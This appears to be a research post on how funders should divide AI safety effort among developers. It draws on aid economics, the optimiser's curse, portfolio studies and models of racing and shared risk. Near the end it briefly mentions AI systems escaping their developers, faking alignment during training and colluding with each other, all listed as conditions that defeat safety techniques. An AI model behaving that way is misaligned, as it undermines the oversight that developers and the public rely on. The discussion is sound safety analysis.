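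That doesn't directly refute Collier and Dollar, because they used a different measure of policy and more countries. But Cogneau and Naudet report that critics also attacked their later equation as narrow and fragile. Llavador and Roemer's own estimate is another reason for caution. They used Burnside and Dollar's data with a slightly different equation, and the link between aid and good management had a p-value of 0.11, which most economists wouldn't accept as statistically significant.

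To see what this does to the efficient allocation, suppose extra aid has the same effect everywhere that Collier and Dollar estimated for a policy rating of 3.3:

extra growth = 0.61 − 0.072 × aid

The maximiser should then give each of the three equally poor countries in the earlier table 3.6% of national income, instead of 1.8%, 3.6% and 5.4%. The richer country still gets nothing. So the challenge removes the penalty for bad policy but keeps the preference for poor countries.

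Weak evidence for an effect doesn't show that the effect is zero, so that conclusion goes too far. A donor who thinks it equally likely that Collier and Dollar's estimate is right and that policy makes no difference should use the average of the two. The three poor countries would then get about 2.7%, 3.6% and 4.5%. As the evidence gets weaker, the best allocation moves gradually towards equal treatment.

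How much good aid does may also depend on something other than a country's policies. Cogneau and Naudet cite one estimate in which aid does less good in the tropics. If that is right, a maximiser should give less to countries with a handicap they can't remove, and fairness conflicts directly with achieving the greatest benefit. They also cite an estimate by Guillaumont and Chauvet in which aid does more good in economically vulnerable countries, which would make helping disadvantaged countries the best use of the money as well.

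### Making a recipient easier to help

So far the donor has taken each country's tractability as given. Bourguignon and Platteau (2025), in *Aid allocation with optimal monitoring*, point out that a donor can change it by paying to check where the money goes. In their model, a donor divides aid between two countries and decides how much of each country's aid to spend on monitoring. The rest goes to the government, and some of it is lost to theft or waste. More monitoring reduces these losses but uses up money that could have reached the poor.

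For their simulations they used a simple formula:

share lost to leakage = 1 ÷ (g + b√m)

Here g is the quality of the country's own governance, m is the share of aid spent on monitoring, and b is how well monitoring works. Taking b as 5, an invented value, gives these results for each dollar of aid:

| | Worse-governed country (g = 2) | Better-governed country (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the poor without monitoring | 50 cents | 80 cents |
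| Best share to spend on monitoring | 8% | 1% |
| Reaches the poor with the best monitoring | 65 cents | 81 cents |

A dollar does 60% more good in the better-governed country without monitoring, but only 25% more with the best monitoring. A donor who measured tractability before deciding how to monitor would therefore overestimate the difference between the countries and might wrongly give the worse-governed one nothing.

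Bourguignon and Platteau prove that this pattern holds for a much wider class of formulas. The donor should monitor the worse-governed country more closely, which narrows the gap but never closes it. The poor in that country always end up better off than they would under light, uniform monitoring, but the poor in the better-governed country may lose some of the aid they would have received under it.

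When a donor closely supervises its aid to a worse-governed country, that country's share of the budget can rise or fall. Each dollar does more there, which is a reason to send more. But the country's poor also become less badly off, which is a reason to send less, especially for a donor who cares most about the very poorest. The country's share is therefore a bad measure of how well the donor is treating it, because a smaller amount with close supervision may help its people more than a larger amount without it.

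The paper is theoretical, but it cites some evidence that supervision works. Kilby studied 1,426 World Bank projects completed between 1981 and 1991 and found that supervision improved their performance, especially when it came early. Chauvet and colleagues used the same data and found that better supervision helped most where the interests of donor and recipient were furthest apart. If that is true more generally, supervision may help most with the recipients who look hardest to help.

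Bourguignon and Platteau accept that monitoring all countries equally may be easier to justify, particularly when a country's bad governance has historical causes beyond its present government's control. In the example, though, if both countries were monitored at 1%, only about 60 cents per dollar would reach the poor in the worse-governed country. Its government would avoid an embarrassing level of scrutiny, but its poorest citizens would receive less of the aid.

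### When a developer resists safety work

Suppose Developer C, which offers safety researchers little more than desks, could give them access to its models tomorrow but chooses not to. In Llavador and Roemer's terms, that is a lack of effort, and C has no claim to compensation for it. But the people its models put at risk didn't make that choice. For them, C's refusal is a circumstance outside their control, as the climate is for a farmer.

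The same difficulty exists with countries. Cogneau and Naudet cite the economist Amartya Sen's warning against treating nations as people. A villager has little influence over the national budget deficit, so it is hard to see why the deficit should reduce her claim to help. Some citizens can at least vote their government out, but most people exposed to an AI model have no say in how its developer behaves. Whether C is to blame therefore matters when a regulator decides whom to punish, but it shouldn't determine how much protection the public gets.

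Even so, sending ten researchers to C protects nobody if they can't achieve anything there. A funder may be able to do more for the public without C's help, for instance by paying outside researchers to test the public version of C's model.

A better argument for giving less to a resisting developer is that it might encourage cooperation. Bourguignon and Platteau describe a model by Svensson in which the donor can't see how hard governments are trying to reform. To keep them trying, the donor gives less after bad results, even though people then need more. The threat works because governments want the money. If C regards safety researchers as a nuisance, taking them away gives it no reason to cooperate and leaves the public worse off. Withholding something C wants, such as free computing power or an evaluator's approval that its customers ask for, would be more likely to work.

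The funder could also use some of its effort to make C easier to help. In the example with thirty researchers and no existing safety staff, the best split (18, 9 and 3) gives a total benefit of 25.0 on the logarithmic curve. Suppose two of the thirty negotiate better access to C's models instead of doing research. If they raise C's tractability from 1 to 2, the best split of the remaining 28 is about 15, 8 and 5, and the total benefit rises to 25.7. If they raise it only to 1.5, the total falls slightly below 25.0, and they would have done more good as researchers. The numbers are invented, but a funder could make the same comparison before it rejects a developer as intractable.

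Success in such negotiations depends on leverage, and aid donors have far more of it than philanthropic funders of AI safety. In December 2022 the European Union withheld €6.3 billion from Hungary over how it might use the money. A philanthropic funder offering a rich company a few free researchers has nothing comparable to withhold. A government has much more leverage if it can make access for evaluators a condition of selling a model in its market, so the same developer may be far more tractable for a government than for a charity.

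## Can differences in tractability be measured well enough?

A funder who calls one developer ten times as tractable as another is making an estimate, and nobody can look up the true figure. Random errors in such estimates don't cancel out when a funder maximises expected benefit, because most of the effort goes to the recipients with the highest estimates, and those estimates are the most likely to be too high.

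### The optimiser's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the **optimiser's curse** in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who always picks that option will overestimate its value by an average of 0.85. With ten options the average overestimate is 1.54, because more estimates mean more chances of a large error.

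The proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate *a* and the option that is truly best *b*. Then

estimate of a − value of a ≥ estimate of a − value of b ≥ estimate of b − value of b

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right-hand one holds because no estimate is higher than a's. The estimate of b is right on average, so the final difference averages zero. Therefore, the difference for the chosen option must average zero or more.

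The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If those values are −1, 0 and 1 and the noise is the same, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21. The 2006 paper reported much smaller overestimates, 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error after Tim Nieman pointed it out.

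Errors that all the estimates share do less harm. If several plans for developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a bad guess will raise or lower the estimated value of all of them. Likewise, a funder who overrates all safety research by a factor of two will be wrong about the total benefit but will still divide the budget correctly.

### Correcting for noise

*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed. The analyst treats each estimate as uncertain and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with what they expected before the analysis. If the errors and the true values both follow bell curves, the result is simple:

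corrected estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average)

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

True variance measures how much the recipients really differ, and noise variance measures how far the estimates tend to differ from the true values. An estimate's w is near 1 when the estimate is precise, so it hardly changes, and near 0 when it is noisy, so it ends up close to the average.

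The same formula works for ratios of tractability if we apply it to their logarithms. Suppose recipient X looks ten times as tractable as recipient Y, the two estimates are equally noisy, and neither recipient has any safety effort yet. The corrected ratio is then 10 to the power w. On the square-root curve, effort should be proportional to the square of tractability, so X should get 100 times as much effort as Y if we take the uncorrected ratio at face value.

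| Noise variance ÷ true variance | Corrected ratio | Best share for X | Benefit lost by an equal split | Benefit lost by trusting the raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect estimates) | 10 | 99% | 23% | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 91% | 11% | 2% |
| 9 | 1.26 | 61% | under 1% | 16% |
| Worthless estimates | 1 | 50% | none | 23% |

As the estimates get noisier, the best division moves closer to equal shares. A maximiser who knows nothing about the two recipients will split the effort equally, which is the argument from ignorance in quantitative form. But the shift is slow, and even when the estimates contain as much noise as true variation, X should still get ten times as much as Y.

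In this example, trusting the raw estimates works better than an equal split until the noise variance reaches about twice the true variance, after which the equal split does better. The corrected division does at least as well as either in every row, provided the funder knows how noisy the estimates are.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the ranking. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first is labelled 50, which is almost exactly right. The other nine estimates could be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of them is 60, but each of these boxes holds 45. Picking the box with the highest estimate therefore yields fewer coins than picking the one with the reliable label. A funder could make the same mistake by choosing a developer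 that nobody has studied over one with a long record of letting researchers work.

Other commenters ask where the starting expectation comes from, since a bad one would make the corrected figures wrong too. In the table, one funder could give X 91% and another 61% from the same raw estimates, because they disagree about how noisy those estimates are. They could also disagree about which average to use. A funder who pulls the estimate for a closed developer towards the average of all developers will get a higher figure than one who pulls it towards the average of other closed developers.

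A funder can measure the noise by having two assessors rate the same developers without talking to each other. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their ratings (on the logarithmic scale) equals w. A correlation of 0.5 would correspond to the second row of the table. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the estimated correlation would be very uncertain. If both assessors rely on the same gossip, their shared errors will push the correlation above w, and the funder will trust the ratings too much.

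Ben-Haim also doubts that people can supply the probabilities, and he offers a rule that doesn't need them. The funder sets the lowest acceptable benefit, then picks the option that could fall short of its estimate by the largest multiple of its usual error and still reach that level. Suppose work at Developer A should produce 10 units of benefit, give or take 5, and work at B should produce 6, give or take 1. A funder who needs at least 4 units should choose B, which could fall short by twice its usual error, while A could fall short by only 1.2 times its own. A funder who needs at least 6 should choose A, because B has no margin for error. The rule guards against bad estimates without favouring equal shares. If benefit is proportional to effort, an equal split would rank between A and B in both cases.

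### How far do solutions really differ?

Ord's data on health programmes contain large errors, so the true differences are probably smaller than they look. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd collected every comparable dataset he could find, covering health, education, American social policy and climate change. In the large datasets, the top 2.5% of programmes looked about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Todd thinks the real figure is perhaps 3 to 10 times, and probably nearer 3.

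His main reason is that the programmes at the top have probably had good luck. He cites the economist Eva Vivalt, who used existing studies to predict the result of the next study of the same kind of programme. Her median error was 99% of the actual result. Todd also gives the example of a thousand people who buy lottery tickets. The tickets all have the same expected value when they are bought, even though one turns out to be worth a fortune and the rest nothing. Similarly, data on past programmes can show a huge spread even if nobody could have told the programmes apart in advance.

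The size of the correction depends heavily on the noise. The researcher Greg Lewis estimated that if cost-effectiveness estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the top programmes are about half as good as they look. When Todd repeated the calculation with a correlation of 0.5, the top programmes were 50 times worse than they looked. A correlation of 0.5 means that the noise variance is three times the true variance, and with that much noise the tenfold difference between X and Y would shrink to a factor of 1.8.

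Bednets against malaria are one case in which later work checked an early estimate. In the data Ord used, they prevented the loss of 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell's estimates implied about 6. Todd attributes some of the fall to other donors having taken the best opportunities, but most of it to errors in the original figure. The new figure is barely above the old median of 5, but the two aren't comparable because nobody has scrutinised the median programme as closely. GiveWell still rates bednets among the best options it knows, so the early ranking was useful even though the estimate has since fallen by a factor of 15.

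Narrower comparisons tend to show less spread. In the data on British schools, the best programmes were only 2.2 times as effective per pound as the mean. Todd suggests this may be because the data covered few kinds of programme, and because most of the figures combined many studies, which reduced noise. A comparison among frontier developers would also be narrow, since they would all be doing roughly the same kind of work.

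Some differences between recipients are easy to measure. Todd notes that the malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times Kenya's and about 50 times India's, and the benefit of a bed net rises in proportion to the risk of infection. He guesses that plausibly good organisations doing the same work differ by only about a factor of two. A funder can therefore have good evidence about where people need help without knowing much about which organisation provides it best.

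About 70 of the 370 or so American social policies in the data left people worse off. A funder who spread money evenly without measuring would fund those too, so even noisy evidence is valuable if it can screen out the worst options. Todd thinks dropping the bottom half and picking at random from the rest would roughly double the expected benefit.

Todd's corrected range is a judgement rather than a statistical result, and he would like to see a more rigorous analysis. He expects the spread to be another 2 to 10 times larger once it includes research and lobbying, which trials can't easily measure. Most AI safety work is of this kind. The true differences may be large there, but the estimates will also be noisier, and the right correction depends on how large the differences are relative to the noise.

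### Equal splitting in investment

Investors face a similar problem and have much better data. The standard method for choosing a portfolio uses past returns to estimate how much each asset will earn, how much it will fluctuate and how closely it will move with the others. It then calculates how much to put into each asset to get the best balance of return and risk. The simple alternative, called 1/N, puts the same amount of money into each of N assets.

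DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. Some of the models included adjustments to reduce estimation error. The test was out of sample, which means that each model had to perform on returns it had not seen. The comparison used three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates
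- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the risky portfolio
- turnover, which is how much trading the strategy requires

None of the 14 models did consistently better than 1/N on any of these. Errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from optimisation.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimisers would need to beat equal shares. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they got about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

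Later papers, including Tu and Zhou (2011) and Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), claim to have found rules that beat 1/N. Tu and Zhou's rule mixes the equal split with an optimised portfolio, much as the correction for noise moves an estimate only part of the way towards the average. Li worries that a rule may look good only on the few datasets chosen to test it, and so compares 13 such rules with 1/N across many datasets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the 2009 study and concluded that 1/N is still hard to beat.

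Another reply is that 1/N beats only investors who ignore what they know. An article in the pensions trade magazine Benefits Canada argues that basic tools and reasonable intuition can get an investor much of the way to an efficient portfolio. The article gives an opinion and doesn't test it, but the point is fair. A model based only on the last ten years of returns may predict that a boom will continue when an experienced investor would not.

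The result applies only partly to safety effort. With 25 assets, an optimiser has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 relationships between pairs. A funder choosing among three developers mainly needs to estimate three tractabilities. Investors have also bid up the price of any asset that looks obviously better, which narrows the differences in expected return. Safety work has no such market, so a developer that welcomes researchers may well remain several times as tractable as one that doesn't. But the funder has far less data than the decades of monthly returns available to investors. The investment studies are good evidence that optimising on noisy estimates can do worse than not optimising, but they don't show that developers are about equally tractable.

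### Large grants and small grants

Research funding is closer to safety work, because it pays for people whose results are hard to predict. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews studies of whether a few large grants produce better science than many small ones. The researchers screened 3,567 search results and ended up with 92 papers, of which 24 had data on the link between funding size and performance.

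Nineteen of these looked at the size of grants. In 17, larger grants did no better, did worse, or brought smaller and smaller gains above some level. The other two found that more money went with better results, but neither checked whether the gains tailed off. Four of the studies give an idea of the range:

- Berg examined 2,938 American medical grants. Above about $250,000 to $300,000 per laboratory, more money brought only modest gains, and above about $750,000 the number of papers fell.
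- Doyle and colleagues examined 1,755 American mental-health grants and found diminishing returns above about $4.5 million.
- Gallo and colleagues sorted 227 projects into nine levels of funding and found no significant difference in citations between the levels.
- Fortin and Currie followed 374 Canadian scientists. Funding explained between 3% and 28% of the differences in their scientific impact.

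None of the 24 studies assigned grant sizes at random. Ten only correlated money with results, and the other 14 tried to adjust for other differences. If funders give the biggest grants to the best scientists, a simple correlation will make large grants look more productive than they are, so the weak results are more striking. But large grants may go to fields with expensive equipment, where each paper costs more, which would make the grants look less productive. Most studies also measured performance by counting papers or citations, which could miss a rare breakthrough.

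Danthi and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether experts can rank projects. In 2009 an American institute that funds heart and lung research paid for 458 grants that met its usual cut-off and, with money from that year's economic stimulus, 165 that did not. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the two groups had similar numbers of citations per million dollars. If reviewers had been good at predicting value for money near the cut-off, the first group should have done better. The result is weaker evidence about projects that reviewers ranked far apart.

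Supporters of concentration argue that serious research needs a critical mass of people and equipment, and that many small grants mean more paperwork. The argument has some merit, since Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. They also cite several studies in which productive teams averaged about five to eight people. This counts against splitting thirty safety researchers into thirty separate posts, but three groups of ten would be large enough.

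The funders in these studies had already rejected many applicants, so the evidence is about how to divide money among people reviewers thought good enough to fund. It doesn't support giving the same amount to everyone who applies.

### What a funder can measure in AI safety

No published estimate of the returns to AI safety work is reliable enough to rank developers. Global health researchers can count deaths, but the worst harms that AI safety work aims to prevent are rare or have never happened, so funders have to count something else. Papers are a poor measure, because one developer may let its researchers publish while another keeps everything secret. The number of flaws that evaluators find is also a poor measure, because a careless developer might fix none of the fifty found in its model, while a careful developer might fix the only two found in its model before release.

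A more useful test would be for the funder to record its predictions before it places anyone. It might predict, for example, that researchers at A will get three safeguards adopted within a year and that researchers at C will get none. After enough placements, the funder could compare its predictions with the results and use them to estimate w. The number of safeguards would still be a rough measure, since some matter far more than others.

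A funder can count the safety staff a developer already has more easily than it can judge what another researcher would achieve there. When estimates of tractability are noisy, existing staff should therefore have more influence on the division. In the earlier example of thirty researchers, Developers A, B and C had k values of 6, 3 and 1 and existing safety teams of 40, 10 and 0. The best division on the logarithmic curve changes as follows:

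| How much the funder trusts its k values | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Half (noise and true variance equal) | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Not at all | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In this example, a funder who is less sure about tractability sends less effort to the developer with the best reputation. The last row matches the division worked out earlier for a funder who can't rank the three developers at all. These figures depend on counting the existing staff correctly. If some of A's forty people do safety work in name only, the funder will send too few researchers to A.

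### Spreading effort in order to learn

A funder that never sends anyone to Developer C will never find out whether its low opinion of C was right. So even a funder that cares only about expected benefit has a reason to try recipients other than the one that looks best.

Suppose an evaluator has twelve months to allocate. Each month at A produces 6 units of benefit. C is probably a waste of time, producing 1 unit a month, but there is a one-in-five chance that it would produce 16. The expected benefit of a month at C is

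0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4

Spending all twelve months at A produces 72 units. Suppose one month at C reveals which kind of developer it is. The evaluator's expected output that month is 4 units, 2 fewer than at A. The evaluator then stays at C if it yields 16 units a month, and otherwise moves to A, which yields 6. Each of the remaining eleven months produces an average of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8 units. The expected total is 4 + 88 = 92 units, 20 more than going straight to A.

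An evaluator who committed in advance to six months at each developer would expect only 60 units, because one month is enough to learn about C and the other five would usually be wasted. The trial is also worth less when there is less time to use the answer. With two months left it breaks even, and with one month left it loses 2 units.

Real trials don't settle the question so quickly. Suppose a year of experience gives an estimate whose noise variance is nine times the true variance, and each year's errors are independent. If X looks ten times as tractable as Y after one year, X should get 61% of the effort. If it still does after nine years, averaging has reduced the noise variance to the level of the true variance, and X should get 91%. As evidence accumulates, the funder has less to learn from Y and so more reason to act on what it already knows.

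A method from computer science called the upper confidence bound handles this trade-off by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In one common version, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest

average result so far + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the total number of trials, n is the number at that option and c sets how much the decision-maker values exploring. At any given N, an option with 25 trials gets a fifth of the bonus of an option with one. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this kind of optimism when deciding what to investigate, but counting the remaining uncertainty against an option when making the final decision. A funder could follow that advice by sending one researcher to a promising but little-known developer and waiting for the results before sending ten.

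The value of learning also depends on who else will use the answer. A forum comment on *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* argues that research into an uncertain but promising option is especially valuable because many other people may change their plans as a result. If an evaluator spends a month at C and publishes an account of it, several funders could avoid repeating the trial. A confidentiality agreement would limit that benefit to the funder who paid.

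Recipients also change, so old evidence loses value. A developer may open its models to researchers after a change of management or close them after an embarrassing report. A funder who learned in 2024 that C was hopeless should probably check again, though it might learn nearly as much from a few conversations with people who have worked there as from another placement.

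## How the risks from several developers combine

The value of safety work at one AI developer may depend on how safe the others are. If a disaster at any developer would harm everyone, making one developer very safe achieves little while another stays dangerous. The earlier examples added up the benefits at each developer as if they were independent. That is reasonable for trachoma operations, because curing a patient in one village does the same good whatever happens in the next.

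This example uses new, invented numbers. Without outside help, Developer A has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and Developer B has a 40% risk. A funder has four units of safety effort, and each unit spent on a developer halves that developer's remaining risk. The best way to divide the units depends on how the two risks combine.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough.

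Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the total effort of its builders, or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, perhaps only the highest matters. When the lowest point matters, every section should be built to the same height, since any extra height elsewhere is wasted. Under the other two rules, whoever can build most cheaply should do all the work.

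de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction for AI, between problems that depend mainly on one actor and problems that need many actors to contribute. People in AI safety tend to use two other images. A commenter on *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* asked whether safety at a developer is more of an "O-ring process" or a "swiss-cheese process". An O-ring is a rubber seal, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although most of the shuttle was working. Slices of Swiss cheese have holes, but something can pass through a stack of them only where the holes line up. The commenter was asking about safety inside one company, but the same images apply to several companies.

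The weakest-link rule favours equal shares only if the developers start out equally safe, and A and B start at different levels of safety.

### When any failure is a catastrophe for everyone

Let *a* and *b* be the risks that remain at A and B after the funder's help. If either failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, and the two failures are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

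Without help, the total risk is 46%. The table shows the total risk that would remain under each division of the four units. In the last column, B is harder to help, so halving its risk takes three units instead of one.

| Units to A and B | Risk left at A | Risk left at B | Total risk | Total risk if B is harder to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.25% | 24.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 24.0% |
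| 2 and 2 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.25% | 27.1% |
| 3 and 1 | 1.25% | 20% | 21% | 32.6% |
| 4 and 0 | 0.6% | 40% | 40.4% | 40.4% |

The best split gives one unit to A and three to B, which leaves both developers with a 5% risk. Each unit halves a developer's remaining risk, so it achieves the largest reduction at the developer with the most risk left. Maximising expected benefit therefore equalises the remaining risk rather than the effort. Splitting the effort equally does no better than sending all four units to B.

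Even if B is three times less tractable, giving it three of the four units is still narrowly the best split in whole units. If the funder could divide units, B should get slightly more than before, about 3.45 units. Each unit achieves less there, but B's risk also stays high for longer, so there is more left to remove. Halving B's risk would have to take about fifteen units before an even split became better.

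A developer that nobody can help makes work at the others less valuable. Suppose a third developer also has a 40% risk and refuses all help. Giving one unit to A and three to B then leaves a total risk of 45.9%, compared with 47.4% if each gets two. The uneven split's advantage falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5, because there is a 40% chance that the third developer causes a catastrophe however safe A and B are.

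Gan (2026) assumes this kind of chain in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake in the future. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows them all, just as sending all four units to A leaves the total above 40%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly warns of shared commercial losses, saying that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. It compares this to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, since the public might stop trusting every developer after an accident at one.

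The assumption fits best when several developers have dangerous systems at the same time and none of them can contain another's failure. It fits less well if B is so far behind that its models couldn't cause a catastrophe. In that case, B's 40% is the wrong starting number, however careless B is.

### When only the first developer matters

Even if everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, perhaps only one developer will be in a position to cause it. Suppose the first developer to reach some critical capability settles the outcome, because its system either causes the catastrophe or prevents later systems from doing so. If A has an 80% chance of being first,

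total risk = 0.8a + 0.2b

Without help, A and B each contribute 8 percentage points to the total risk. The best split is now two units each, which leaves a total risk of 4%. Giving three units to one developer and one to the other leaves 5%, and giving all four to either developer leaves 8.5%.

Equal shares are best with these numbers because A's better chance of being first exactly offsets its lower risk. If each developer had a 50% chance of being first, a split of 1 and 3 would be best again. If A had a 90% chance, 3 and 1 would be slightly better than 2 and 2.

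The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Choosing less safety makes a team more likely to win, but only the winner's choice affects the probability of disaster.

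A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* measures enmity. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the teams settle on a level of safety as follows:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ.
3. The team wins with probability 1/n anyway, so the cut adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster.
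4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster would be 50%. With five teams, the risk would be 80%. If enmity between two teams fell to 0.5, both would take full precautions. A funder who believed this model might do more good by building trust between A and B, or by persuading them to merge, than by supporting safety work at either.

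In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. For two teams with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability or both teams' capabilities. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to skimp on safety.

Because safety work slows developers in this race, a funder who helps one developer may change who wins. In the A and B example, suppose each unit takes 10 percentage points off the recipient's chance of being first and gives them to its rival. With three units at A and one at B, A's chance of being first falls from 80% to 60%. The total risk is then 8.75% instead of 5%, because the safer developer is less likely to be first. Extra tests before every release could have this effect, but researchers who bring their own computing power might not slow A at all.

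More recent work also often treats the race as having one winner. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), everyone bears the cost of a catastrophe equally, while the winner takes nearly all of the prize. Because players bear the same cost whether they win or lose, it doesn't discourage anyone from racing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game in which two companies choose each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Only the winner faces the risk built up by its unsafe steps, while the loser keeps its earlier earnings however recklessly it played. These are assumptions, and neither the models nor the game shows that real developers are in such a race.

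*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. Several developers might reach advanced AI close together, or espionage and independent discovery might stop any one of them from keeping it to itself. If B reaches it three months after A and A can't stop B, B's risk also counts, so the chain is the better model.

### When one method protects everyone

Some safety work can help several developers at once. Suppose the four units produce a method that both developers adopt, and each unit halves the risk at both. A's risk falls to 0.6% and B's to 2.5%, so even if a failure at either would be a catastrophe, the total risk is only 3.1%. The sum rule applies because contributions to the method add up wherever people make them. Where researchers work matters only if it affects their productivity. If they would make twice as much progress at A, or at an independent institute, they should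 all work there.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models safety in a similar way. Two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a constant rate *g*. The risk depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms pause when the leader is a distance *D* above it, the threshold takes *D/g* to catch up, so doubling *g* halves the dangerous period. In this model, work that makes only the laggard safer achieves nothing unless the laggard later takes the lead.

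Faster safety progress also makes it easier for the two firms to hold back without a government forcing them to, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Fudenberg and Koh find that perpetual racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

A shared method protects B only if B uses it. Suppose researchers at A develop the method and A is certain to adopt it. If B refuses, the total risk stays at 40.4%. Putting all four units into the method therefore has a lower expected risk than the 1 and 3 split only if B is more than about 82% likely to adopt it. A funder could instead put two units into the method and two directly into B. The total risk would then be 4.9% if B adopts the method and 12.25% if it doesn't. With a 70% chance of adoption, this mixed plan has an expected risk of 7.1%, compared with 14.3% for the method alone and 9.75%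 for the 1 and 3 split.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often performance. Developers more readily adopt methods with a low safety tax, but Dung and Mai find that those methods tend to share the same weaknesses.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose instead that A and B back each other up. For example, A's systems might be able to detect and stop a dangerous system that escaped from B, and vice versa. A catastrophe then requires both developers' safeguards to fail. If the failures are independent, the risk starts at 10% × 40% = 4%, and the four units reduce it to 0.25%. Any division of the units between A and B gives the same result, because each unit halves the product wherever the funder spends it.

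The result is very different if both developers rely on the same techniques. When the funder gives each developer two units, A's safeguards fail 2.5% of the time and B's fail 10% of the time. If everything that defeats A's safeguards also defeats B's, both fail together 2.5% of the time, ten times as often as if their failures were independent. The two units spent on B are wasted because B's safeguards add no protection. Spending all four units on A would have reduced the risk of both failing to 0.6%.

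Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail in one case out of ten billion. If they always failed together, the risk would be 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

To see how much overlap to expect, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. The conditions were:

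- developers who can't or won't pay the safety tax
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- systems that learn early in training to pretend to share human goals
- collusion between AI systems
- narrow training that produces bad behaviour in many other areas
- tasks for which checking an answer is not much easier than producing one
- systems that behave well in training but generalise from it dangerously

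| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated ones more likely | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
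| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns of activity inside a model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques require the fewest resources to adopt, and they share five weaknesses. So if one funder sends researchers to improve human feedback at A and another sends them to improve AI feedback at B, much of what defeats one technique may defeat the other. A safeguard with different weaknesses can be worth more even if it is less reliable. If the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%, while adding one that fails independently 20% of the time cuts it to 2%.

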